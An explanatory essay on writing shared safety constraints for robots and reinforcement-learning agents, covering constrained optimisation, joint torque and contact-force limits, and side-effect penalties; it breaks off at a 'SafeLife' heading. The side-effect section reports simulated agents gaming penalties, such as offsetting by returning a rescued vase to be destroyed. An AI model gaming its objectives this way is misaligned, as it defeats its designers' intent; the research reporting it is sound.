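# Writing shared safety constraints for robots and software agents, and what gets left out

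## What a shared safety constraint is and how one is written

A shared safety constraint is a rule that a machine should obey whatever task it is carrying out. In the usual example, someone who asks a visiting friend to make toast or clean the dishes expects the friend not to break any plates. Nobody states this rule, and it applies whichever job the friend is doing. A household robot given the same request will follow the rule only if somebody has supplied it or the robot has learned it in some other way.

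Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* to introduce a method for inferring such rules from recordings of experts at work. They grant that some constraints, such as a cap on the torque in a robot's joints, are easy to write down. But they say that the plate rule and others like it are hard to formalise as a mathematical condition that a computer can check, and that the robot's users easily forget to state them because a human helper would have understood them anyway.

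Both claims are plausible, but Kim and colleagues offer them as motivation and do not test them. Their experiments use only simulated robots, involve no users, and measure how well a learned rule matches the true one. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, had earlier given a slightly different reason for the same kind of research, that a robot with many tasks has too many constraints for a user to program them all. This is also an assumption. Testing Kim and colleagues' two claims requires cases in which people tried to write such rules or left them out.

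### The constrained problem

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the training of an agent by trial and error. At each moment the world is in some state s, which in a kitchen would include the position of the robot's arm and of every plate. The agent takes an action a, such as moving the gripper to the left, and the world passes to a new state, partly by chance. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Usually training produces the policy and nobody writes it by hand. A reward function r gives a number to each combination of state and action, and J(π, r) is the total reward that the policy collects over a run of T steps, averaged over everything that chance might do:

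J(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest J(π, r) and considers nothing else. A constraint is a condition that behaviour must satisfy however much reward breaking it would bring. To write one in the same language, the designer adds a cost function c, for instance 1 at the step where a plate breaks and 0 at every other step, together with a limit δ. The problem becomes:

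maximise J(π, r) over all policies π, subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ

This model, with its reward and separately measured cost, is called a constrained Markov decision process ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action). Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it the de facto standard. It allows any number of costs, each with its own limit. Current robots use it too. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), discusses SafeVLA, which applies such a cost limit while training a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements.

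The common way to solve the problem folds the cost into the reward with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier. In this Lagrangian form, the search over policies works against a search over λ:

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J(π, r) + λ (J(π, c) − δ)

The procedure Kim and colleagues set out starts with λ at zero. Each round trains a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the combined reward r − λc, measures the policy's average cost J(π, c), and adds η(J(π, c) − δ) to λ, where η is a step size. The procedure resets λ to zero if it becomes negative. As a result, λ rises when the average cost exceeds the limit δ, which gives cost more weight in the next round, and falls when the average cost is below δ. At the end, the procedure returns a mixture of all the policies it trained, from which the robot draws one at random.

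### How a constraint differs from a penalty

Instead of using a multiplier, a designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every broken plate, but the agent may still choose to risk breaking plates if the penalty is too small. For example, a robot might have a hurried route that earns 5 more reward than the careful one but breaks a plate with probability 0.1, while the careful route breaks none. If the penalty is 20, it applies on average in only one hurried run out of ten, so it lowers the average reward by 0.1 × 20 = 2. The hurried route still earns 3 more than the careful one, so the agent takes it. The penalty would have to be above 50 to change that choice. A limit of 0.01 on the probability of a breakage would rule out always taking the hurried route, however much extra reward it earned.

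OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, draws the same contrast using a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly. Under a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it.

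Anyone can work out the figure of 50 in the plate example because the numbers are given, but a real designer rarely has them before training. According to Ray and colleagues, there is no way to look up the correct penalty for a desired level of safety before running the algorithm. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may keep the agent from learning anything. Choosing a penalty is even harder when the harm and the benefit have no common unit. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of trading a pedestrian's life against battery efficiency.

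Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, measured the tuning problem by training a small classifier under the requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, 15 of them brought the average to the 70% target. Accuracy in those runs was 84%, against 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might well have found a workable weight, and results from a classifier may not carry over to a robot. Still, the result fits the plate arithmetic, in which a weight sets how much safety is traded for other goals and only indirectly determines the level of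 safety.

They also argue that limits help with accountability, which seems at least as important for safety rules. A finished agent either meets a limit or doesn't, and anyone who loosens the limit has visibly changed the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight also loosens the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties for soft preferences, where no threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable. If a household would trade one plate for 50 units of reward, a penalty of 50 represents that preference exactly. Collisions are different, according to Chou and colleagues, because a car must avoid them altogether rather than accept a penalty for them.

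### On average, with high probability, at every step

The limit of 0.01 allows the robot to hurry in some runs, which its author may not have intended. J(π, c) is an average, so a robot that hurries in one run out of ten, chosen at random, breaks a plate with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and meets the limit exactly. It also earns 0.5 more per run than a robot that is always careful. If these two routes are the only options, hurrying in one run out of ten is the best policy that meets the limit.

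Such mixing is a general feature of the model. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that a constrained problem may have no deterministic optimal policy, so the search has to include policies that choose at random. The older *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, under standard assumptions, a problem with K limits on long-run average cost has an optimal policy that randomises in at most K states.

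The Lagrangian procedure finds the mixture by adjusting λ after each round. With a step size of 10, each hurried round raises λ by 10 × (0.1 − 0.01) = 0.9. After 56 such rounds, λ has passed 50 and the agent switches to the careful route. Each careful round then lowers λ by 0.1, so from then on the agent takes about nine careful rounds for every hurried one. A fixed penalty can't reproduce this, because the agent always hurries if the penalty is below 50, never hurries if it is above 50, and has no reason to prefer either route if it is exactly 50.

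Whether one hurried run in ten is acceptable depends on what the household wanted, and the formula has to specify this. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways of writing the limit, three of which cover the main distinctions.

| The limit holds | Condition | For the plates |
|---|---|---|
| On average | E[total cost of a run] ≤ δ | The mean number of plates broken per run stays below δ |
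| With high probability | P(an unsafe state occurs during the run) ≤ δ | Runs with any breakage at all are rare |
| At every step | P(c(s, a) ≤ ξ) = 1 at each step | No single action may carry a cost above ξ |

A robot can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose one robot breaks a single plate in one run out of ten, and another drops and breaks a stack of a hundred plates in one run out of a thousand. Both break 0.1 plates per run on average, so any limit on the average number accepts both or rejects both. A limit of 0.01 on the probability of any breakage in a run rejects the first robot and accepts the second.

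The limit at every step prevents the robot from meeting the constraint by mixing risky runs with safe ones. If c is the risk that an action breaks a plate and ξ is 0.01, the robot may never take the hurried route, even in one run in ten. But small risks can still accumulate. A run of a hundred actions, each with an independent risk of 0.01, breaks at least one plate 63% of the time. A designer might therefore want a limit for each step and another for the whole run.

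Much of the research uses the average, partly because it has the same mathematical form as the reward and so fits the Lagrangian method. Gao and colleagues warn that meeting an average budget does not make any individual run safe. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) raises the same objection for cars that must stay in their lane and drones that must avoid trees, where the designer cares about the chance of ever reaching the unsafe state. However, Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of steps spent in one, so a tight limit on that average is a cautious substitute for a limit on the probability.

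### Omission, misstatement and unenforced rules

Everything so far assumes that someone has already written c. Ray and colleagues report the criticism that constraints only move the problem, since a designer who can get a reward function wrong can also get a cost function wrong. They answer that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. That may be so, but a plate can get broken for different reasons, which can require very different fixes.

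An omission is a constraint that should apply but that nobody wrote. Suppose the owner tells the robot to keep away from the hob and the baby, but does not think of the plates. The robot clears the table at full speed and breaks one. The specification, which is everything written down about what the agent should do and avoid, has no rule against this. A person or a method has to supply the missing rule.

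In a misstatement, the rule exists but has the wrong threshold, scope or weight. The owner might type 0.1 instead of 0.01, protect the plates but not the glasses, or set a penalty of 20 when it needs to be above 50. The owner has to correct the rule, because the robot already follows it as written and stricter obedience would not help.

An unenforced rule is correct as written, but nothing makes the agent obey it. For example, the settings may contain the right limit while the robot's route planner was trained only for speed and receives no input from the settings. Lagrangian training can include a period when the limit is not enforced. In the example above, the robot hurries in all of its first 56 rounds, even though the limit already applies. This is harmless in a simulator, but a robot in a real kitchen would break plates. Kim and colleagues mention violations during training as a known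 weakness of the plain method, and use a damped version of the multiplier update to reduce them. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) describes an added layer that corrects each action. In two simulated tasks, this layer kept the running total of violations at zero, while agents trained with penalties in the reward failed to stay safe.

An investigator can tell the three apart after an accident by checking whether the specification has a line about plates and, if it does, whether obeying that line would have saved the plate.

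### One rule for many tasks

The reason to write a constraint once is that tasks with different rewards often share the same dangers. Ray and colleagues observe that a reward function for assembling one product may be of little use for assembling another, whereas a rule against striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building. They call this a conjecture about what transfers well, and it is easy to believe for the plate rule. A household with K tasks has K reward functions and a single c, and the policy for each task must satisfy J(π, c) ≤ δ. Adding a task therefore requires only a new reward function.

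A penalty does not carry over so easily. If the robot earns 5 for haste when it makes toast, the penalty must exceed 50. The penalty must exceed 10 if the robot earns 1 for haste when it lays the table, and 200 if it earns 20 because guests are waiting. The limit of 0.01 stays the same in all three cases. Ramirez and colleagues argue more generally that a limit means the same thing in the next task because it has the units of the thing it limits, while a weight depends on the scale of the other rewards.

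A mistake in the reward for making toast affects only that task, but a shared cost function that nobody wrote is missing from all K problems. Training will then produce a policy that breaks plates in every task where that saves time. A robot that does twelve jobs a day, each with a hurried route like the one above, would break at least one plate on 72% of days. If its owner responds by adding a penalty to the toast task, that fixes only one of the twelve jobs.

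## Joint torque and contact force limits

Kim, Swamy and colleagues gave the torque cap as their easy case. It is easy because an engineer can measure torque, look up how much the joint can take, and check afterwards whether the robot stayed below that limit. Limits on joint speed and on the force of contact with people have mostly the same advantages. But a robot can obey all three of these shared constraints and still push a plate off a table.

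### A real arm's limits

Torque is turning force. A push of 10 newtons (N) at the end of an arm 0.5 m long puts a torque of 10 × 0.5 = 5 newton-metres (N·m) on the shoulder. In an electric motor, torque rises with current, and the heat in the windings rises roughly with the square of the current, so twice the torque makes about four times the heat. Gears have a separate limit, because too much load bends or strips their teeth.

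Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2026) describes an arm with seven joints that weighs about 18 kg, reaches 855 mm and carries up to 3 kg. The limits for each joint also appear in Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*, the manual for people who write their own control software:

| Limit | Joints 1–4 | Joint 5 | Joint 6 | Joint 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque (N·m) | 87 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
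| Speed (radians per second) | 2.62 | 5.26 | 4.18 | 5.26 |
| Acceleration (radians per second squared) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Change in torque (N·m per second) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A speed of 2.62 radians per second is 150 degrees per second.

A controller can enforce such a limit by clipping the command or stopping the robot. If it clips, a command of 100 N·m is reduced to 87 N·m, and the robot keeps moving, though not quite as commanded. The software that Franka Robotics documents does something like both. It adjusts a trajectory that breaks a "recommended" condition and immediately aborts the motion if the trajectory breaks a "necessary" one. One necessary condition limits changes in the torque command to 1,000 N·m per second. The arm takes 1,000 commands per second, so two successive commands may differ by at most 1 N·m.

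The speed limit becomes stricter as a joint approaches the end of its range. If q is the joint's angle and q_max the end of the range, the highest permitted speed towards that end is

v(q) = √(2a(q_max − q)) − b

with a cap at the maximum in the table and a floor at zero. The square root is the textbook formula for the highest speed from which something that brakes at rate a can stop in the remaining distance, and b is a margin. For joint 1, a is 6 and b is 0.66. With half a radian left, the joint may move at 1.8 radians per second, and with a tenth of a radian left, at 0.44. An engineer could work out most of this rule from the joint's braking ability, without trying different values to see how the robot behaves.

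### Legged robots trained under limits

A robot that learns to walk needs to meet the limits during training too. Its policy usually sends each joint a target angle, and a simple controller applies torque in proportion to the joint's distance from that target. On Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motors should not exceed 3 N·m, the factor is 4 N·m per radian. A joint at rest one radian from its target gets a command of 4 N·m, a third over the limit. Clipping the command to 3 N·m would protect the motor, but the leg would move more slowly than the policy was trained for, and the robot might fall.

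Designers usually discourage such commands with a penalty in the reward, alongside penalties for slipping, stumbling and jerky movement. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) reports that these reward functions often have ten or more terms and take several months to tune. The paper keeps only three terms, for following the commanded speed, using little torque and moving smoothly, and turns the rest into 11 constraints. The torque constraint limits the average share of joint readings outside the permitted range to 2.5%. That range comes straight from the robot's description file, which lists its parts and their ratings.

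For each constraint, their training method adds a multiple of log(d − J) to the objective, where J is the average cost and d is the limit. This term, used instead of a Lagrange multiplier, falls without bound as the cost approaches the limit, so it strongly penalizes policies whose cost is close to it. The logarithm is defined only when the cost is below the limit, but an untrained policy usually exceeds several limits. They therefore temporarily raise each violated limit to slightly above the current cost, then lower it again as the policy improves.

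Kim, Oh and colleagues used the method to train seven simulated robots weighing from 11 to 135 kg, including the two-legged Atlas, and all seven met their constraints. From one robot to the next, they changed only one reward coefficient and some constraint settings that depend on size and shape. They then checked about 25 minutes of sensor data from a real robot, Raibo, walking outdoors. Torque readings were out of range 0.2% of the time, speed readings 0.1% and joint angles 0.7%, all well below the permitted 2.5%.

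They also tuned a reward function with twelve terms on Raibo and then used it to train Anymal C, a robot twice as heavy. That controller followed speed commands poorly and held its legs far from the intended posture, while the version with constraints carried over well. This fits Ramirez and colleagues' argument that limits carry over more easily than penalty weights. But the twelve weights were meant only for Raibo, and on Raibo the controller trained with them followed commands more closely than the constrained controller. The two did about equally well once both used the same formula to reward tracking.

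They also describe how an engineer might teach a simulated robot to trot without scraping its body or slipping. With penalties, this takes nine rounds. To stop the slipping, the engineer tries a penalty weight of 1, then 100, then 10,000, which makes the robot perform its main task badly, and then reduces it to 1,000. With constraints, it takes three rounds, one for each problem. This is an illustration by people who favour constraints, so the ratio of nine to three should not be taken too seriously.

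*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler method to train Solo-12. Whenever the robot violates a constraint, the training program reduces all reward from that moment on by a fraction that grows with the violation. Suppose the largest recent torque violation was 1.2 N·m, a joint is now 0.6 N·m over its limit, and the maximum reduction is 25%. The robot then loses an eighth of that reward (0.25 × 0.6/1.2). In simulation on flat ground, at least one joint exceeded the 3 N·m limit 0.5% of the time, against 8% for the paper's reproduction of an earlier method, and the robot also earned more reward.

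The reduction in future reward has to be gradual. In a version where any violation removed all future reward, the robot never learned to walk. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the untrained robot was always violating some constraint, so it never received any reward to learn from.

On a real obstacle course with stairs, a slope and a platform, the robot succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A variant that also treated the commanded walking speed as a constraint succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time.

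Some of the constraints concerned style, such as keeping the body level. That is sensible on flat ground, but a robot has to tilt to climb, and the success rate fell to 34% when these rules applied everywhere. The rules were misstated because their scope was too wide. In the main version, the researchers switched them off on uneven ground. The torque limit needed no such exception, since a motor can overheat on stairs as easily as on a floor.

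Both methods leave some violations, so a robot trained by either still needs a controller that clips its commands or stops it. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally for a separate safety layer that the learned model cannot bypass. Dangerous physical failures are rare, it argues, and training for good average results does not ensure that a hard limit holds in the worst case.

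### Contact with people

A torque limit protects the arm's motors and gears, but it protects people the arm touches less well. The force at the hand is the torque divided by the distance from the joint. If joint 1 of the Franka arm turns with 87 N·m, the hand pushes with about 100 N at full reach, but 290 N at 0.3 m. Franka Robotics' datasheet lists separate safety functions, most of which have a probability of dangerous failure below one in ten million per hour. They include limits on position, speed and distance, but none on torque or contact force.

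The best-known contact limits are in ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2016), a technical specification for industrial robots that work alongside people. Slides by Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, summarise its approach. The specification sets limits for 29 places on the body, at the onset of pain. It limits force for blunt contacts and pressure for contacts with smaller, more angular surfaces. The basic values apply when the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand against a table, and a scaling factor raises them for brief knocks. The clamping limit for hands and fingers is 140 N, roughly the weight of 14 kg, according to *Compliance of the Hand-E Gripper with ISO 10218-2:2025*, a page by the gripper manufacturer Robotiq.

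DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers' association, describes two sources for the limits, a search of published injury data and a project with the University of Mainz that mapped pain thresholds by pressing a small angular plunger against the body. The pressure limits are set at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, so about three out of four people would feel slight pain before the robot reached the limit. The limits therefore depend on both measurements and a decision about how many people may feel pain.

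Fraunhofer IFF later tested more than 100 volunteers, using a pendulum for knocks and a pressing device for clamping. Its final report, published by DGUV, says that the existing limits came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them on human subjects. This criticism seems too strong for the pressure limits, given the Mainz project, but it is fair for the force limits. For blunt clamping of the palm, the new data led to a proposed limit of 150 N, close to the existing 140 N. The proposed limit for the temple was only 60 N. The force at which clamping the palm began to hurt varied widely between people, averaging 118 N with a standard deviation of 77 N.

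To turn a force limit into a speed limit, an engineer can treat the body part as a spring. Let k be its stiffness, F the permitted force and v the speed of the robot relative to the person. The energy of the collision goes into compressing the spring:

½mv² = F²/(2k), so v = F/√(mk)

Here m combines the moving mass of the robot with the mass of the body part, through 1/m = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body. Suppose the Franka arm, holding a plate, has an effective mass of 9.6 kg and strikes a person's hand with a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. If the scaling factor for knocks is 2, the permitted force is 280 N, m is about 0.56 kg, and the speed limit is about 1.4 m/s. The robot's hand can move at up to 2 m/s, so it would have to slow down near people's hands. A chest recoils much less. If it has a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, the same permitted force gives a limit of about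 0.6 m/s.

ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), the standard for installing industrial robots, now contains most of the specification's requirements. Annex M gives the contact limits, and Annex N gives the method for validating them. Both annexes are informative, meaning they give guidance but impose no requirements. Robotiq reports that industry uses Annex M as its benchmark anyway. The annex on how far a moving robot must stay from a person is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply it. The older specification remains in print, and ISO marked it for revision in June 2025.

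Neither document covers a robot that clears the table in someone's home. ISO 10218-2 excludes consumer products, service robots to which the public has access, and any use where non-working adults can reach the robot. The older specification does not apply to non-industrial robots either, although ISO notes that its principles can be useful elsewhere.

### The case for explicit limits

These limits work largely because instruments can measure the quantities they restrict. The Franka arm has a torque sensor in every joint, so its controller can compare each reading with the limit. The limit comes from outside the training process, from what a motor can bear or what a person finds painful. Someone who did not build the robot can then test it. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (peak pressure)* (2021), for example, describes how to measure whether a robot that clamps a body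 part stays within the force and pressure limits.

An inspector can audit a robot against a contact force limit even when nobody understands its policy. The inspector needs a measuring device but doesn't need to know the reward function or how the neural network arrives at its commands. A robot that presses with 160 N where the limit is 140 N fails the audit.

Explicit rules also help with certification. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak edition of the standard, has an annex on its relationship to the European Union's machinery directive. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a machine that follows its normative clauses is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The 140 N figure is not normative, because it is in Annex M, which is only informative.

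The most ambitious argument for explicit limits is that they allow guarantees. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) define physical safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states. They credit this definition with decades of progress on methods that give strong assurances. Given the unsafe set and a good model of the robot, a controller can sometimes rule out in advance any action that would lead into that set. But Kim, Chen and colleagues point out that these methods need both the set and the model, and that neither may be available in an unstructured environment. A guarantee that torque stays within its limit also doesn't rule out other hazards.

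### A plate that breaks within the limits

Suppose a 0.4 kg plate sits on a table, and the coefficient of friction between them is 0.3. To slide the plate, the robot has to push with 0.3 × 0.4 × 9.81 ≈ 1.2 N. If the plate is 0.6 m from the arm's vertical base joint, the push needs a torque of 1.2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.7 N·m from that joint. If the plate moves at a slow 0.1 m/s, the joint turns at about 0.17 radians per second.

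| Quantity | Pushing the plate | Limit | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque at joint 1 | 0.7 N·m | 87 N·m | 0.8% |
| Speed of joint 1 | 0.17 radians per second | 2.62 radians per second | 6% |
| Contact force (limit for clamping a hand) | 1.2 N | 140 N | 0.8% |

The force is only about half the 2.5 N a person needs to guide the arm by hand. The robot also supplies little of the energy that breaks the plate. It supplies about 0.24 joules over a 20 cm slide, while a fall from a 75 cm table releases about 2.9 joules, twelve times as much. Gravity supplies that energy after the robot has let go of the plate, so a limit on the robot's own force or speed does not account for it.

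Tightening the torque limit would not help. The limit would have to be below 0.7 N·m to stop the robot from pushing the plate off the table, but holding the same plate in the air at the same distance takes 0.4 × 9.81 × 0.6 ≈ 2.4 N·m, even without counting the weight of the arm. Any limit low enough to prevent the push would also prevent the robot from putting the plate away in a cupboard.

The standard for industrial robots allows for this kind of problem. ISO explains that the same kind of application can carry different risks depending on whether the robot handles, for example, a small hot metal bolt or a large box of paper tissues. It cannot list every significant hazard, because hazards are often particular to one installation. The standard therefore requires a risk assessment, in which a person looks at the actual workplace and thinks about what could go wrong. In a factory, that person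 might notice the plates. When a household robot arrives with only its torque, speed and force limits, nobody has assessed the kitchen in this way.

In the plate example, the limits are correct and the robot obeys them, so the failure comes from a missing rule. It may still be possible to express that rule mathematically. Sinha and colleagues count a robot arm that does not drop objects as a traditional case of physical safety, because unsafe states can include the state of the robot's surroundings as well as the robot's own. The joint limits refer only to the robot. A rule that protected the plate would have to refer to the plate, and someone would have to define which changes to it count as breaking.

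## Trying to write "do not break things"

Defining "broken" is manageable for a plate. A designer could call a plate broken once it is in two or more pieces, and the household can decide whether chips and hairline cracks count. But people expect a helper to respect a much broader norm, closer to "do not break things", which is much harder to write as a cost function.

### Lists and force limits

The simplest attempt is a list of plates, glasses, bowls and vases, with a penalty of 1 whenever something on it breaks. Breaking anything missing from the list, such as a phone, carries no penalty. Such omissions are easy to make. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) points out that people forget such preferences because their surroundings already satisfy them. The next section covers a theorem about what optimisation does to whatever the designer left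 out.

Each entry also needs its own definition of damage, because one such as "in two or more pieces" doesn't work for every object. A finished jigsaw can fall apart without any piece breaking, and a phone can survive a fall but stop working after landing in a sink full of water.

The designer could instead forbid every change except those on a list of permitted ones. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) mentions a method of this kind, in which the agent asks a human which features of its surroundings it may change. If the designer forgets an entry, the result is a delay or a question, which is usually better than a broken phone. But every task changes something, and few people will want a robot that needs permission to move crumbs.

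A force limit for each object looks more general, but someone has to find out how much force each object can take. For a plate, that depends on where the robot presses, what supports the plate and whether it already has a crack. Force limits also miss falls. The plate in the previous section landed with about 2.9 joules of energy, and whether it survives depends on the floor. If a tiled floor stops it within 1 mm, the average force is about 2,900 N, while a thick rug that gives by 2 cm reduces this to about 150 N. Some damage, such as a plastic bowl melting on a hot hob, involves hardly any force.

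### Causing a breakage

A better rule would be that the robot must not cause a breakage, by whatever means. To apply it, the designer has to choose a baseline state s′ to compare with the current state s. The cost is 1 if an object is broken in s but would have been whole in s′.

One candidate baseline is the state of the kitchen when the robot started work. But if a child then drops a plate, the rule penalizes the robot, and training may teach the robot to keep children away from plates. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests a similar case in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Two of the three penalties tested with this baseline led the agent to take the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

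The inaction baseline is the state the kitchen would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. This correctly leaves out the child's plate and the customer's meal. But suppose a plate is sliding off a tilted shelf and the robot catches it. In the baseline the plate is in pieces, so the robot may smash it a minute later without penalty. If the penalty applies to any difference from the baseline, and not only to breakages, smashing the plate even reduces the robot's penalty. Krakovna and colleagues saw this behavior, which they call offsetting, in a simulation that rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. With most of the penalties they tried, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to be destroyed.

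*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. At each step, it compares what the robot did with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing only at that step. A rescued plate stays whole if the robot does nothing, so smashing it counts. But a plate takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a 75 cm table, and one step before it lands, doing nothing no longer saves it. The method therefore needs a simulator that continues both versions into the future, so that the robot is penalized when it lets go of the plate.

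Even this misses some damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulator predicts this, so the agent receives the penalty when it opens the door. By the next step, though, the broken vase is the default outcome, and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore returns to the inaction baseline, which rewards closing the door but brings back the risk of offsetting.

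The baseline also depends on what "nothing" means. In the 2018 paper, doing nothing has the same effect as switching the agent off for a step. A robot carrying a stack of plates might drop them if its motors lost power, so with a stepwise baseline it could throw them on the floor without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which is not penalized for spilling coffee on its seats because doing nothing leads to a crash. For the plates, the designer could define "nothing" as holding still, but that is a bad default for a robot with a pan of hot oil on the hob. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this research uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. The baseline itself is not guaranteed to be safe.

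### Eggs, parcels and windows

Even if the designer has found a satisfactory baseline, the rule prevents the robot from making an omelette, because the eggs would otherwise have stayed whole. The designer has misstated the rule's scope.

The designer can add an exception for eggs, but then has to protect the painted egg on the mantelpiece. The robot may tear open packaging, but not the wrapping on tomorrow's birthday present. It may break a window to get someone out of a burning room, unless the door is open. Each clause is easy to write once someone has thought of the case, but the designer has no obvious place to stop.

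Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a constraint is too inflexible for this purpose and use a penalty instead. The reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, so eggs need no exception. Walking a slightly shorter path across the room earns too little reward to justify breaking a vase. The drawback, as with the hurried route, is that a high enough reward would also outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

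### Penalising lost options

The penalty in these papers relies on the fact that breaking something usually removes options, so it does not refer to eggs or vases. A robot that has moved a chair can move it back, but no sequence of actions will make a smashed vase whole again. If a formula can measure lost options, it might protect objects that nobody listed.

Relative reachability, the measure in Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, counts the states that the robot can no longer get to:

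d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

N is the number of states. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 otherwise. A discounted version gives a lower value to states that take longer to reach. The agent's reward at each step is the task reward minus β × d, where the designer chooses the weight β.

For example, suppose a robot has to cross a room of three by three squares, from the middle of the left column to the middle of the right column, with a vase on the centre square. Going straight ahead takes two moves and breaks the vase, while going round takes four. There are 17 possible states, 8 with the vase whole and the robot on an outer square, and 9 with the vase broken and the robot on any square. The robot can reach all 17 before it breaks the vase but only 9 afterwards, so stepping on the vase gives d = 8/17 ≈ 0.47,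 and going round gives d = 0.

Suppose the robot earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. Without a penalty, the straight route earns 48 and the detour 46, so the robot breaks the vase. The designer can add a penalty with the stepwise baseline without specifying that vases matter. This penalty applies once, so the robot takes the detour if β × 8/17 is more than 2, which means β above 4.25.

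The measure also improves on an earlier one that checked only whether the robot could return to the baseline state. That earlier measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. Relative reachability has a weaker form of the same problem. Suppose a shelf holds n plates, each either whole or broken, and ignore the robot's position. There are 2ⁿ states, and breaking one plate puts half of them out of reach. Breaking a second removes another quarter, and the tenth removes about 0.1%. After k plates, the total is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so a robot that has already broken nine has almost no reason to spare the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback. That could fix the problem, but someone would still have to decide how much the plates matter.

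Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation replaces the count of states with a set of n auxiliary goals:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ over goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could expect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal, with later reward counting for less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ is a weight like β. Turner and colleagues use this form in their later work, and the 2019 version also rescales the penalty. The auxiliary goals can be random, because an action that ruins many random goals will probably also ruin the ones people care about.

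Suppose that in the room with the vase, each auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches it, multiplied by 0.996 for every step taken. The table gives Q for the robot's possible first moves.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Step on the vase | Start the detour (up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right corner | 0.984 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| Top middle square, vase whole | 0.988 | 0 | 0.992 |
| Bottom left corner | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
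| Average change from doing nothing | 0 | 0.332 | 0.004 |

Stepping on the vase carries a penalty about 80 times as large as that for an ordinary move. The factor 0.996 worked best for Turner and colleagues in a test with a crate. With a factor of 0.9, the penalty would be 0.29 for stepping on the vase and 0.08 for an ordinary move, so the robot would be penalized heavily just for walking about.

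Turner and colleagues drew their goals at random from all possible reward functions, and in their gridworlds five were enough to prevent the damage. They did not need to pick a goal that mentions the object at risk, whereas one of the three goals above mentions the vase.

### Results in SafeLife

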